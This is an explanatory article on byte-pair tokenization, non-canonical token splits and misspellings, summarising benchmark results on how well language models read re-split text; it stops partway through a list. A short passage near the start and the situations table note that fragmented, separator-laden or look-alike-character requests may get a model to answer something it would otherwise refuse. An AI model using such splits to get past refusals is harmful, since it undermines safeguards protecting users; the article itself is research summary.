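# How language models cope with unusual token splits and misspelled text

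## Tokens, and the many ways to split the same text

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The network receives only these numbers, not the letters. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, "the" is number 1169, which doesn't show that the word starts with a t.

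GPT-2's vocabulary also contains "t" (number 83) and "he" (number 258), so 83 followed by 258 spells "the" as well. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of a sequence that GPT-2's tokenizer cannot produce, so GPT-2 was never trained on it. Almost any text can be split into tokens in a great many such alternative ways. Typing errors also lead to unfamiliar token sequences. Language models still read much of this text correctly. How they do so matters partly for safety, because a model may understand and answer a broken-up request that it should refuse.

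### How a tokenizer learns to split text

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a data-compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for machine translation, where systems with a fixed word list had no good way to handle a word outside the list. Their learning procedure is short:

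1. Write every word in a collection of text as a row of single characters.
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols.
3. Join the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and record this as a merge rule.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of merges.

The final vocabulary consists of the starting characters plus one new token per merge. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

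Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a dictionary of four words, low, lowest, newer and wider. The first four merges are r + ·, l + o, lo + w and e + r·, where the dot marks the end of a word. "Lower" is not in the dictionary, but the merges turn its letters into `low` and `er·`, two pieces that the translation system has from its training data.

Current tokenizers mostly start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary with a token for each can spell any text byte by byte. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) counts exactly 256 single-byte tokens in each of three recent open models, Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5-2B, whose vocabularies range from about 130,000 to 248,000 tokens. The number of longer tokens has grown over time. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*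 (2026), GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens in total, while Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000. A larger vocabulary generally offers more ways to split the same sentence.

Before any merging, a fixed rule splits the raw text into chunks, typically at spaces and punctuation. *TokEval* (2026) explains that merges cannot cross the edges of these chunks. A word between spaces therefore gets the same tokens wherever it appears in a sentence. DeepSeek-3.2, GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 all split the text with regular expressions (patterns that match stretches of text), according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026). GPT-2's rule was meant to separate the possessive 's from a name. It works in "OpenAI's system", but Vieira and colleagues found that it fails after "Inc.", where it groups the full stop with the apostrophe and leaves the s on its own. Some newer tokenizers do merge across chunk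 edges, so they have tokens that span several words.

### Why each text has one canonical form

Take a toy vocabulary of eight tokens: `_`, `c`, `a`, `t`, `_c`, `at`, `cat` and `_cat`, where the underscore stands for the space before a word. Suppose that the tokenizer learned its four merges in this order:

1. `a` + `t` gives `at`
2. `_` + `c` gives `_c`
3. `c` + `at` gives `cat`
4. `_c` + `at` gives `_cat`

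For the text `_cat`, the tokenizer starts with four separate characters. The first rule leaves `_`, `c`, `at`. The second leaves `_c`, `at`. The third doesn't apply because there is no longer a separate `c`, and the fourth produces the single token `_cat`.

The order of the rules matters. If the tokenizer applied the third rule before the second, it would get `_` and `cat`, and it would stop there because no rule joins those two. More generally, *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (2023) points out that applying the merges in any order until none fits can give several different results for the same text, and that a fixed order picks out one of them. When the same pair occurs twice in a text, the tokenizer merges the leftmost pair first, which, as Vieira and colleagues note, leaves no ties. The sequence that the tokenizer produces for a text is called the text's canonical tokenization. Any other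 sequence of vocabulary tokens that spells exactly the same text is non-canonical.

You can test whether a token sequence is canonical by decoding it to text, encoding the text again, and checking whether the same tokens come back. Vieira and colleagues prove that for BPE (leaving the chunking step aside), a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of adjacent tokens in it is canonical, so a single non-canonical pair makes a whole document non-canonical.

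The canonical form is usually short, but BPE does not aim for the fewest pieces or the longest ones. In GPT-2, the tokens `Th` and `ing` decode to "Thing", which re-encodes as `T` and `hing`. The made-up word "Thinging" could be spelled with two tokens, `Th` and `inging`, but its canonical form has three: `T`, `hing` and `ing`.

### Counting the alternatives

In the notation of Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, the set of all tokenizations of a text *x* is

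T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x },

where V is the vocabulary and V* the set of all finite sequences of its tokens. In words: everything one can build from the vocabulary that decodes to *x*. The canonical tokenization is one member.

To count the members, go through the text from left to right and ask in how many ways tokens can fill it up to each position. Write N(j) for the number of ways to reach position j, with N(0) = 1. Then N(j) is the sum of N(i) over every earlier position i for which the characters between i and j form a token. For `_cat` in the toy vocabulary:

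| Position | Text so far | Possible last token (ways to reach its start) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | none | 1 |
| 1 | `_` | `_` (1) | 1 |
| 2 | `_c` | `c` (1), `_c` (1) | 2 |
| 3 | `_ca` | `a` (2) | 2 |
| 4 | `_cat` | `t` (2), `at` (2), `cat` (1), `_cat` (1) | 6 |

The six are `[_cat]`, `[_, cat]`, `[_c, at]`, `[_, c, at]`, `[_c, a, t]` and `[_, c, a, t]`.

Counting the possible cuts gives the same number and shows where the growth comes from. A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so there are at most 2^(n−1) splits. For `_cat` that is eight, but the toy vocabulary lacks `ca` and `_ca`, which rules out two and leaves six. No real vocabulary contains every possible string, so real counts stay below this maximum, but they still multiply from word to word. Ten copies of `_cat` in a row have 6^10 tokenizations, or about 60 million. *Where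 is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 tokenizations of the word "Tokens" with the vocabulary of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and more than 10^267 for the paper's own abstract.

Counting the ways to split a text takes little compute because the number of ways to continue depends only on the position reached. This shortcut doesn't work for a language model's probabilities, since each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Geh and colleagues prove that finding a text's most likely tokenization is NP-complete and that adding up the probability over all its tokenizations is #P-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected for either problem. A paragraph also has too many splits to test a model on all of them, so any figure for how well a model copes with unusual splits comes from a sample.

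For "Tokens", Llama 2 assigns about 99.6% of the probability to the canonical `[Tok, ens]` and about 0.4% to the other 51 sequences combined, as one would expect from training on canonical text alone. But Geh and colleagues found that Gemma assigns slightly more probability to `[tongue, less]` than to the canonical `[tong, uel, ess]` (0.518 against 0.474, each with a space before the word). They also let models generate text freely and found that the share of fully canonical outputs fell as the outputs grew longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English. Because a model generates each token based on the ones before it, any non-canonical text it produces becomes part of its own input.

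### Measuring the departure from the canonical form

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a length ratio, the number of tokens in the split divided by the number in the canonical tokenization. In the toy example, the canonical form has ratio 1, `[_c, at]` has ratio 2 and the four single characters have ratio 4. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts extra cuts per canonical token, which equals the length ratio minus one if every cut falls inside a canonical token. Its tests go up to three cuts per token, which gives an average of four tokens for each canonical token.

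The other measure is an edit distance that Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck used in 2025 and that Steger and colleagues adopt. It counts how many tokens one must insert to turn one tokenization into another, ignoring deletions. Turning `[_cat]` into `[_c, at]` takes two insertions, so the distance is 2. Splitting a token into three gives a distance of 3. The distance depends on direction. Going back from `[_c, at]` to `[_cat]` takes only one insertion, so the distance is 1.

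The length ratio measures how finely the text is chopped on average, and the distance measures how many unfamiliar pieces there are in total, so one can change much more than the other. In a sentence of twenty tokens, breaking one token into three gives a ratio of 1.1 and a distance of 3, while breaking every token in two gives a ratio of 2 and a distance of 40. Shifting a boundary doesn't change the ratio at all. `[Th, ing]` in place of GPT-2's canonical `[T, hing]` has a ratio of 1 but a distance of 2, because both tokens are different. "Thinging" as `[Th, inging]` even has a ratio below 1. Ghosh and Jyothi judge that splits shorter than the canonical one are too few to matter in practice, and treat the canonical and character-by-character forms as the two ends of the range.

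That range differs between languages. Ghosh and Jyothi measure ordinary fragmentation as the average number of tokens per word. They find that the canonical form Qwen's tokenizer produces for Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and several other languages is already nearly single characters, so there is little left to split. A ratio that is easy to reach in English may be impossible for a Tamil sentence.

Papers differ in what they mean by "random" tokenization. Zheng and colleagues sample only splits finer than the canonical form, whereas Ghosh and Jyothi sample from the whole set T(x). A third method, which repeatedly cuts a token into two smaller tokens, cannot produce every split. Steger and colleagues point out that it never yields `[re, vol, ution]` if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Two experiments on "random tokenization" may therefore have given their models inputs of different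 difficulty.

### Same text, misspelled text, and text with something inserted

Discussions of "broken" tokens often run together three situations that differ in what reaches the model.

| Situation | Toy example | The text | The token sequence | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tokens for the same text | `_cat` as `[_c, at]` | unchanged | non-canonical | someone who can pass token numbers to the model or change its tokenizer |
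| Misspelling | `_cta` as `[_c, t, a]` | changed | canonical | anyone with a keyboard |
| Separators or look-alike characters inside a word | `_c-a-t` as `[_c, -, a, -, t]` | changed, though people still see the word | canonical | anyone with a keyboard |

In the first situation, the text is correct and only the split is unusual. A person typing into an ordinary chat window cannot cause this, because the service's tokenizer encodes whatever they type in its canonical form. Doing it deliberately requires direct access to the token numbers, which anyone running an open-weight model has. It can also happen unintentionally. Ghosh and Jyothi list several ways in which engineers alter a tokenizer after the model's training, such as removing redundant tokens to save computation or adapting the vocabulary to a new language. The model then receives familiar text split in ways it did not see in training.

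With a misspelling, by contrast, the tokenizer works normally, but no long token fits the misspelled string, so it uses several short ones. In the toy example, swapping two letters turns one token into three. The resulting sequence passes the round-trip test because it is the canonical form of the misspelled text. Some of these sequences will also be in the model's training data, since web pages contain many common typos.

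*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that, at a noise level of 0.1, changing characters altered the token sequences of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama by 0.66 to 0.71 edits per original token, compared with 0.11 for changing whole words. Across five tokenizers, two of them from older text-embedding models, character changes caused about 6 to 10 times as many token edits as word changes. Part of the difference may arise because one wrong character in ten affects roughly four in ten five-letter words, while one missing word in ten affects only one in ten. Either way, sparse typing errors can change most of a text's tokens while leaving it quite readable for people.

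Separators and look-alikes also change the text and yield canonical sequences, but unlike typos they keep the letters in order, or seem to. A hyphen inside a word usually creates a chunk edge that merges cannot cross, so the pieces on either side stay separate and the model gets extra tokens that belong to no word. A look-alike substitution is invisible to a human reader. The Cyrillic letter а looks like the Latin a, but it takes two bytes instead of one, and no merge rule for English words applies to it.

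Researchers tend to mention all three situations together because they all fragment words, but a result about one is only indirect evidence about the others. For example, spelling `_cat` as four separate characters and typing it with hyphens both give the model single letters, but only the first leaves those letters next to each other.

### What happens to the tokens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers with the same structure. The model first looks up a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, for each token. It learned one such vector for every vocabulary entry during training. The vectors then pass up through the layers, and each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its own result to them. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

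A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the token's vector. The MLP processes each position separately, adding to its vector the result of a learned calculation on that vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

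Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, which matters when a word is split. When the model receives `[_cat]`, it looks up a single vector that training has fitted to the word. When it receives `[_c, at]`, the vector it looks up for `_c` has to serve for many words beginning with c, and nothing at that position can reflect the `at` that follows. The last piece is the first position where the model can represent the whole word, and attention has to bring information from the other pieces there.

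Developers train these networks in stages. Pretraining, by far the longest, teaches the model only to continue text, and the result is a base model. Given a request for a recipe, a base model may write the recipe, or it may continue with three more requests, as if the text came from a forum. Further training turns it into an instruct model, the kind used in chatbots. The first step is usually supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good answers. Special markers separate the user's turn from the model's, and the training normally corrects the model only on the tokens of the answer, so it learns to respond to instructions but not to write them. A second step often trains the model on comparisons between answers, made by people or other models. Models learn to refuse largely in these later stages, from examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Some developers publish the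 intermediate versions. Zheng and colleagues used those of two model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, to find the stage at which a model starts to give fluent answers to oddly split text.

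## How well models read correctly spelled text in unfamiliar tokens

The simplest way to measure how much a model depends on its canonical tokens is to ask it the same questions once in those tokens and once in others, then compare the scores. Zheng and colleagues did this with three instruct models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. (The figure before the B is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, in billions.) The scores here come from instruct models because base models mostly respond to non-canonical tokens with garbled text, for reasons the next section explains.

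### English benchmarks

The test used 20 public benchmarks. Eleven are multiple choice, with questions about school science, cause and effect or what a pronoun refers to, and the model is told to return only its answer. The other nine allow free-form answers and include trivia, maths problems and questions about a passage. The model received each question in canonical tokens, in a randomly drawn finer split, and split into single letters.

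Zheng and colleagues then divided each score by the score with canonical tokens and averaged the ratios over the benchmarks. They call this average "retention".

| Model | Random split | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen solves 87.3% of the problems when the text is in canonical tokens and still solves 78.8% when every letter is a separate token. OLMo's score falls from 73.9% to 38.1% with the same change.

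Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) got similar results for Qwen in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, where they ran the letter-by-letter test on four of the same benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, Qwen's score fell 9.1 points from 85.3, compared with 9.2 points from 85.6 in the test by Zheng and colleagues.

Benchmark scores depend on reading and on everything else needed to answer a question. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, came closer to measuring reading alone. They showed OLMo-2-7B a passage in randomly re-split tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and measured how well the model predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next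 token) averaged about 2.5, equivalent to a probability of 8%. With the first copy, surprisal fell to about 0.06, or 94%. So even OLMo, the weakest of the three models in the table, recovers nearly all the wording of a re-split passage when it only has to copy it. Copying is easier than answering a question because the model can look up each word as it goes. Still, the result suggests that much of OLMo's loss on the benchmarks comes from difficulty using the words rather than identifying them.

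### Where the averages mislead

Retention includes the points that a model would get by guessing. In the Winograd benchmark, a model chooses which of two options a pronoun refers to, so guessing would score about 50. Qwen's score falls from 72.4 to 45.8 when it gets the text letter by letter. That counts as 63% retention, although the score is no better than guessing. On Winogrande, a harder set of the same type, Qwen scores only 46.0 even with canonical tokens, so its 93% retention there is not evidence that it kept any ability.

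A fairer comparison uses only the points above the guessing level. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options, OLMo drops from 85.4 to 36.4, keeping 43% of its score. Guessing would score 25, so OLMo's margin over guessing falls from 60.4 points to 11.4, which is 19% of the original margin. Qwen drops from 94.4 to 90.8 on the same questions, and the correction lowers its retention only from 96% to 95%. The published averages therefore overstate the robustness of weaker models the most.

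AlpacaEval is a useful exception because it consists of open-ended requests, of the kind people type into chatbots, with no right answers to guess. A language model judged each model's answers to re-split input against its answers to canonical input, so a win rate of 50% would mean no difference in quality. Splitting the input letter by letter barely affected the quality of Qwen's answers, which won 48.2% of the comparisons, while Llama's won 42.5% and OLMo's 38.7%.

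Longer texts are not consistently harder to read. On DROP, where the model answers from a passage, Qwen scores 88.2 whether the text is split into canonical tokens or single letters, and Llama loses 5 points with single letters. On BoolQ, which also supplies a passage but asks a yes-or-no question, Llama loses 17.2 points with single letters and 19.2 with random splits. This is one of the few cases where single letters lowered the score less than larger random pieces did.

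Qwen's result also holds in Chinese. When the text was split into single characters, with one token per character wherever the vocabulary has one, its scores fell by 3.6 points on a Chinese version of MMLU (a broad test of school and university subjects) and by 2 points on Chinese maths problems.

### Finer splits and weaker models

Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout to vary how finely they split the text. This version of BPE skips each merge with a chosen probability, so a higher probability leaves more short tokens. They tried probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 and grouped the resulting splits by length ratio. Retention generally fell as the ratio rose, and the trend in the task average is statistically significant (p = 0.003). Jain and colleagues similarly found that OLMo failed more problems on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, when they re-split a larger share of the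 prompt's tokens.

The losses also differ greatly between models. ARC-Easy is the benchmark with the most models tested on text split into single letters. In the table below, the Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B rows come from Zheng and colleagues, and the rest come from Yang and colleagues.

| Model | Canonical | Letter by letter | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 93.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 93.3 | 2.3 |
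| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3 | 85.6 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.3 | 69.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6 | 65.1 | 24.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 52.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 53.3 | 33.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 85.4 | 36.4 | 49.0 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 83.5 | 25.1 | 58.4 |

With few exceptions, the higher a model's ordinary accuracy, the less accuracy it loses on unfamiliar tokens. Ordinary accuracy varies by only 13 points across the models, but the most accurate model loses very little while the least accurate drops to chance level. Larger models lose less within a family, as with the three Qwen models and the two Gemma models. Size predicts little between families, since Mistral with 7 billion parameters loses more than twice as much as Qwen with 1.5 billion. Yang and colleagues looked for an architectural feature that would explain such differences and did not find one.

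### Tasks where another split helps

The model knows the canonical split best, but another split is sometimes more informative. Zheng and colleagues built four tasks where they expected a different split to help and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them. They grouped the digits differently for arithmetic and split the text into single characters for the other three tasks.

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
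|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers | 36.5 | 70.2 |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Writing words whose initials spell a given string | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5 | 73.5 |

The arithmetic gain is the largest and the easiest to explain. Llama's tokenizer cuts a number into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8492079913 becomes `849`, `207`, `991`, `3`. The alternative starts from the right, as people do when they write 8,492,079,913. Take one of the test's own sums:

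8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395

If the two numbers are split into groups from the right and the model writes its answer that way too, each group of the answer depends on the two groups in the same place and a carry. The last groups, 913 and 482, add up to 1395, which gives the last group of the answer, 395, and a carry of 1. The next groups give 079 + 278 + 1 = 358, the next 492 + 877 = 1369, and the first 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. With groups from the left, the answer's groups (`133`, `693`, `583`, `95`) don't line up with those of the two numbers, because the answer has one more digit.

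*IGC* (2025), which describes a calculator module added to Llama 3.1 8B, explains that when digits are grouped from the left, the token that holds the hundreds digit depends on the length of the whole number, which is harder for a model to learn than a fixed position.

The effect also appears in models other than Llama. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), Singh and Strouse added commas to numbers so that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would read the digits in groups from the right, and accuracy improved greatly. Any user can do this by typing the commas. The benefit was smaller for the larger models.

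Letter counting improves for a different reason. Each of the 1,001 questions is about a string that is a single token in Llama's vocabulary, so the model normally receives one number for the whole string and has to recall the spelling from training. Splitting the string into letters makes this recall unnecessary. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested how well models know the spelling of their tokens and found that Llama3-8B spelled 94% of them without error, but Amber-6.7B only 59%. All the models in that test got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later ones.

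Yet even when every letter is visible, Llama still miscounts in more than a quarter of cases, so hidden spelling cannot be its main problem. In *CharBench*, which uses a much larger set of questions, Uzan and Pinter (2025) similarly found that how a word splits into tokens was only weakly related to whether models counted its letters correctly. The length of the word and the number of letters to count mattered more. But on questions about a letter's position, models did worse when the token containing that letter was longer.

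*SyntaxBench* (2026) gives the tokenizer a larger role. Models often counted characters better in random strings than in English, which the paper attributes to random strings splitting into shorter tokens (1.9 characters on average, against 3.2 for English). Models still did better on random strings when the strings compared had equal numbers of tokens. But at equal numbers of tokens, the English strings usually have more characters to count, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tokens from that of string length.

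In the acronym task, the model must write one word for each letter of a random five-letter string such as "isman". A tokenizer may well split that string into `is` and `man`, which hides the letters and suggests two words. Here again, splitting the string into single characters shows the model each letter it needs to use.

The gain on code is harder to explain. The model reads a program and picks one of four descriptions of what it does, which seems to have little to do with spelling. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters may give the model more direct access to the written form, but they don't test this. The gain also doesn't extend to all code tasks. On HumanEval, where the model has to write the program, re-splitting the prompts made OLMo perform worse.

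Splitting text into single characters doesn't always help, even on tasks about letters. CUTE, one of the 20 benchmarks, tests how well models rearrange and edit letters, words and sentences. With letter-by-letter input, Llama's score on it fell from 68.0 to 52.7, and Qwen's from 70.0 to 61.2. The four tasks in the table were built to favour a different split, so they show that such tasks exist but not how common they are.

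Some splits also help on individual problems for no apparent reason. Jain and colleagues found HumanEval tasks that OLMo solved only with a re-split prompt. They drew 256 random splits for each of five problems, and 20 of the 1,280 splits led to a working program. Starting from those 20, they joined neighbouring tokens one merge at a time and kept a merge only if the program still worked. This produced 459 more successful splits for three of the problems and none for the other two. Re-splitting is an inefficient way to get solutions, because sampling many answers to the canonical prompt solved more problems for the same amount of input.

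### Other languages

English makes up much of a typical tokenizer's vocabulary and much of the training text, so a model may cope with unusual splits better in English than in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this in July 2026 on 27 languages. They used Llama-3.1-8B again, along with Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on six tasks. Four are multiple choice, MGSM consists of school maths problems, and MLQA requires the model to extract the answer from a passage. They re-split the whole prompt, including the answer options, and for random splits they averaged the results over five draws. They measured the relative drop, which is 100% minus retention.

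| Model | Average canonical score | Drop, random splits | Drop, letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama is the only model in both studies. Its losses are about twice those in English, where it dropped by 12.3% under random splits and 20.6% letter by letter. Ghosh and Jyothi describe Qwen as the most robust of the three models, but their figures support this only for letter-by-letter input, since Gemma drops least under random splits.

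The table also weakens the rule that stronger models lose less. Llama and Qwen have nearly the same average score with canonical tokens, but Llama loses more than twice as much with unfamiliar ones. Ordinary accuracy can therefore be only part of the explanation, even though the more accurate models did lose less on ARC-Easy.

Differences between languages are just as large. Ghosh and Jyothi tested models on a multilingual version of the ARC science questions. Qwen kept almost all of its accuracy in English however finely they split the text, but lost more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Gemma's accuracy fell steeply in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque at the finest splits.

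Ghosh and Jyothi link these differences to how many tokens per word a language already needs in canonical form. Their most detailed evidence is a statistical model that predicts whether the answer to a single question is correct after re-splitting, based on whether it was correct before and how fragmented the question already was. The link is clear within English, where one more token per word cuts the odds of a correct answer to about a third (a coefficient of −1.11), and within Chinese (−0.97). It is slight within Basque (−0.14) and Italian (−0.15), where one more token per word lowers the odds by only about 13%.

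This pattern also cannot hold for languages that Qwen's tokenizer already cuts nearly into single characters, which Ghosh and Jyothi left out of the main comparison. An average Gujarati sentence has about 13 possible tokenizations with Qwen's vocabulary and about 10^60 with Gemma's, so letter-by-letter input lowered Qwen's science score in Gujarati only from 54.3 to 52.8, while Gemma's fell from 60.8 to 50.3. A small drop in a heavily fragmented language may just mean that the new split was almost the same as the usual one.

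Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether longer prompts explain the loss by using splits at most 5% longer or shorter than the canonical one. They concluded that the loss largely persists, but their numbers show this less clearly. With splits of equal length or slightly longer, the average score on the science questions falls from 78.3 to 75.5. This 3.6% drop is less than half the 8.5% drop for Qwen under unrestricted random splits. (The canonical average matches Qwen's.) A split of nearly the canonical length probably also shares most of its tokens with the canonical one, so the smaller loss could come from fewer unfamiliar pieces as well as from the shorter prompt. The effect also differed by language, with Hungarian dropping from 78.9 to 71.1 and English from 88.0 to 87.9.

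Ghosh and Jyothi also tested the models' internal vectors instead of their written answers. They took the vector at the last token of a sentence and checked whether the most similar vector in another language belonged to its translation. All three models matched translations best with canonical tokens. Other splits made the matches only slightly worse for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and affected Thai the most. Qwen again held up best. Gemma did worst, although random splits had affected it least on the six tasks.

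### Short answers against multiple choice

The two studies contradict each other on whether unfamiliar tokens do more harm to short-answer or multiple-choice performance. Zheng and colleagues found that retention was 2 to 6 percentage points higher for short answers than for multiple choice, across all three models and both kinds of split. They suggest that a model writing a longer answer soon has its own words to build on, and those are in canonical tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi report that short-answer tasks are more sensitive.

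The reversal cannot come from the two studies drawing their random splits differently, because it also appears with letter-by-letter input, which involves no sampling. With that input, Llama's drops are 17% for short answers and 23% for multiple choice in the first study, and 45% for short answers and 39% for multiple choice in the second.

The choice of tasks explains more. Ghosh and Jyothi use two short-answer tasks, one of which is school maths, where models lose a lot. Zheng and colleagues use nine, and in their English study every model dropped more on GSM8K, a school maths test, than on the average short-answer task. If GSM8K had been the only short-answer task, Llama's drop under random splits would have been the same for short answers as for multiple choice (14%), and OLMo's would have been larger for short answers. In reading comprehension, Llama lost under 1% on DROP with random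 splits in English but 24% on MLQA across languages, so the languages or the scoring must play a part in that difference.

Language could matter in two ways. A short answer may require the model to write in a language it knows less well, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, A to D, whatever the language of the question. Models may also benefit less from building on their own canonical words outside English, since Geh, Zhang and colleagues found that models produce non-canonical tokens more often when writing other languages. Neither study tests these ideas.

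However, correcting the scores for guessing removes most of the contradiction. All four of Ghosh and Jyothi's multiple-choice tasks have four options, so a model that understood nothing would score about 25. If the canonical score is C, the percentage drop in the model's margin over guessing is the published percentage drop multiplied by C / (C − 25). On Belebele, a set of reading questions, Llama's score falls by 20%, from 79.8 to 63.6, but its margin over guessing falls by 29%, from 54.8 to 38.6. The last column gives the average corrected drop across the four tasks.

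| Model and split | Short answer | Multiple choice, as published | Multiple choice, above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 26.0% | 22.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 16.0% | 9.1% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, random | 11.3% | 9.3% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, letters | 45.0% | 38.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, letters | 17.7% | 15.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, letters | 16.6% | 23.1% | 34.5% |

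After the correction, multiple-choice scores lose more than short-answer scores in five of the six rows, as in the English study. Even without the correction, Gemma's letter-by-letter result goes against Ghosh and Jyothi's general statement. The correction is rough because it starts from averages over many languages and a model that fails to name any option scores below the guessing level. But it relies only on the 25 points that guessing earns on multiple choice, not on any special property of either study.

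### Larger and newer models

No published study appears to have run a broad set of benchmarks with re-split text on a model with 70 billion or more parameters, or on any model released in 2026. The models tested mostly have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot run the test on closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude through an ordinary chat window.

Ghosh and Jyothi's comparison of three sizes of Qwen3 under random splits comes closest to showing a trend with model size. From 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters, the drop on MLQA shrank from 14.6% to 12.0% to 10.8%, and the drop on the maths problems in MGSM shrank from 21.1% to 19.9% to 16.2%. On the multiple-choice tasks, the smallest model's results are unusable because it often didn't answer with a letter as instructed, but the largest model again lost slightly less than the middle one. The gains are gradual, and even the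 largest model has plenty of room to improve on maths.

Across model families, too, larger models don't always handle re-split text better. Jain and colleagues compared models on HumanEval and found that Qwen3-8B solved almost as many problems with re-split prompts as with canonical ones, while Gemma showed a much larger gap. The only Gemma model they list is Gemma 3 27B, which is more than three times the size of the Qwen model.

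## Understanding a split word and continuing the text are different abilities

Base models respond to unfamiliar tokens very differently from the instruct models that produced the benchmark scores. Zheng and colleagues split AlpacaEval requests into single letters and gave them to models from successive training stages of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 (which builds on Llama 3.1). They measured spelling as the share of words in an answer that appear in a list of the 10,000 most common English words. Neither of the two base models scored above 0.317. The models repeated themselves and misspelled words by doubling letters or using wrong ones, as in "Yoou" and "haviin".

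Yet some of this near-nonsense was on topic. In one request, a person who likes having guests at home asked for a recipe. A base model replied, in garbled spelling, that it was glad the person enjoyed having guests, then began repeating itself. To write about guests and homes, it must have recovered those words from single letters.

The later training stages answered fluently, and much of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

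### Which part of fine-tuning makes the difference

To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on pairs of instructions and answers. The fine-tuned model's answers to letter-by-letter requests had a spelling score of 0.786. Even flawless prose would score below 1, because many correct words are not on the list. They then repeated the training several times, changing one thing each time.

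The researchers first tested whether models avoid copying a request's odd appearance because training usually corrects only their predictions of the answer. They trained a model to predict the whole sequence, including the request, and it still answered fluently, which rules this explanation out.

Next they replaced the special chat markers with the plain words "Question:" and "Answer:". The model was fluent again, so the markers don't have to be special tokens. But the plain labels are not enough by themselves, because the base models that wrote near-nonsense had received their requests in the same question-and-answer form.

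Removing the whole template, so that each answer directly followed its instruction, lowered the spelling score to 0.070. The model had trained on the same instructions and good answers, so good answers alone are not sufficient either. Without a marker, the model also can't easily detect where the request ends, and it may have been adding to the request instead of answering it.

Finally, they kept the chat template but removed the instructions, putting the first part of each answer in the user's turn and the rest in the model's turn. The spelling score was 0.181. The template is therefore not a sufficient cause, even combined with practice in writing fluent text after it. In this version the model's turn always continues the user's turn in the same style, so training doesn't teach the model that the style can change at the marker.

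To answer fluently, models therefore seem to need training examples in which a recognisable marker separates the request from the reply, and the reply is a new piece of text. The score differences are large, but they come from one small model and one dataset, and the published training recipe lists a single random seed.

### Do models mistake a split for a misspelling?

Zheng and colleagues explain the difference between base and instruct models with an argument that has three premises:

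1. Both kinds of model recover the word from its pieces.
2. Both treat the unusual split as a misspelling.
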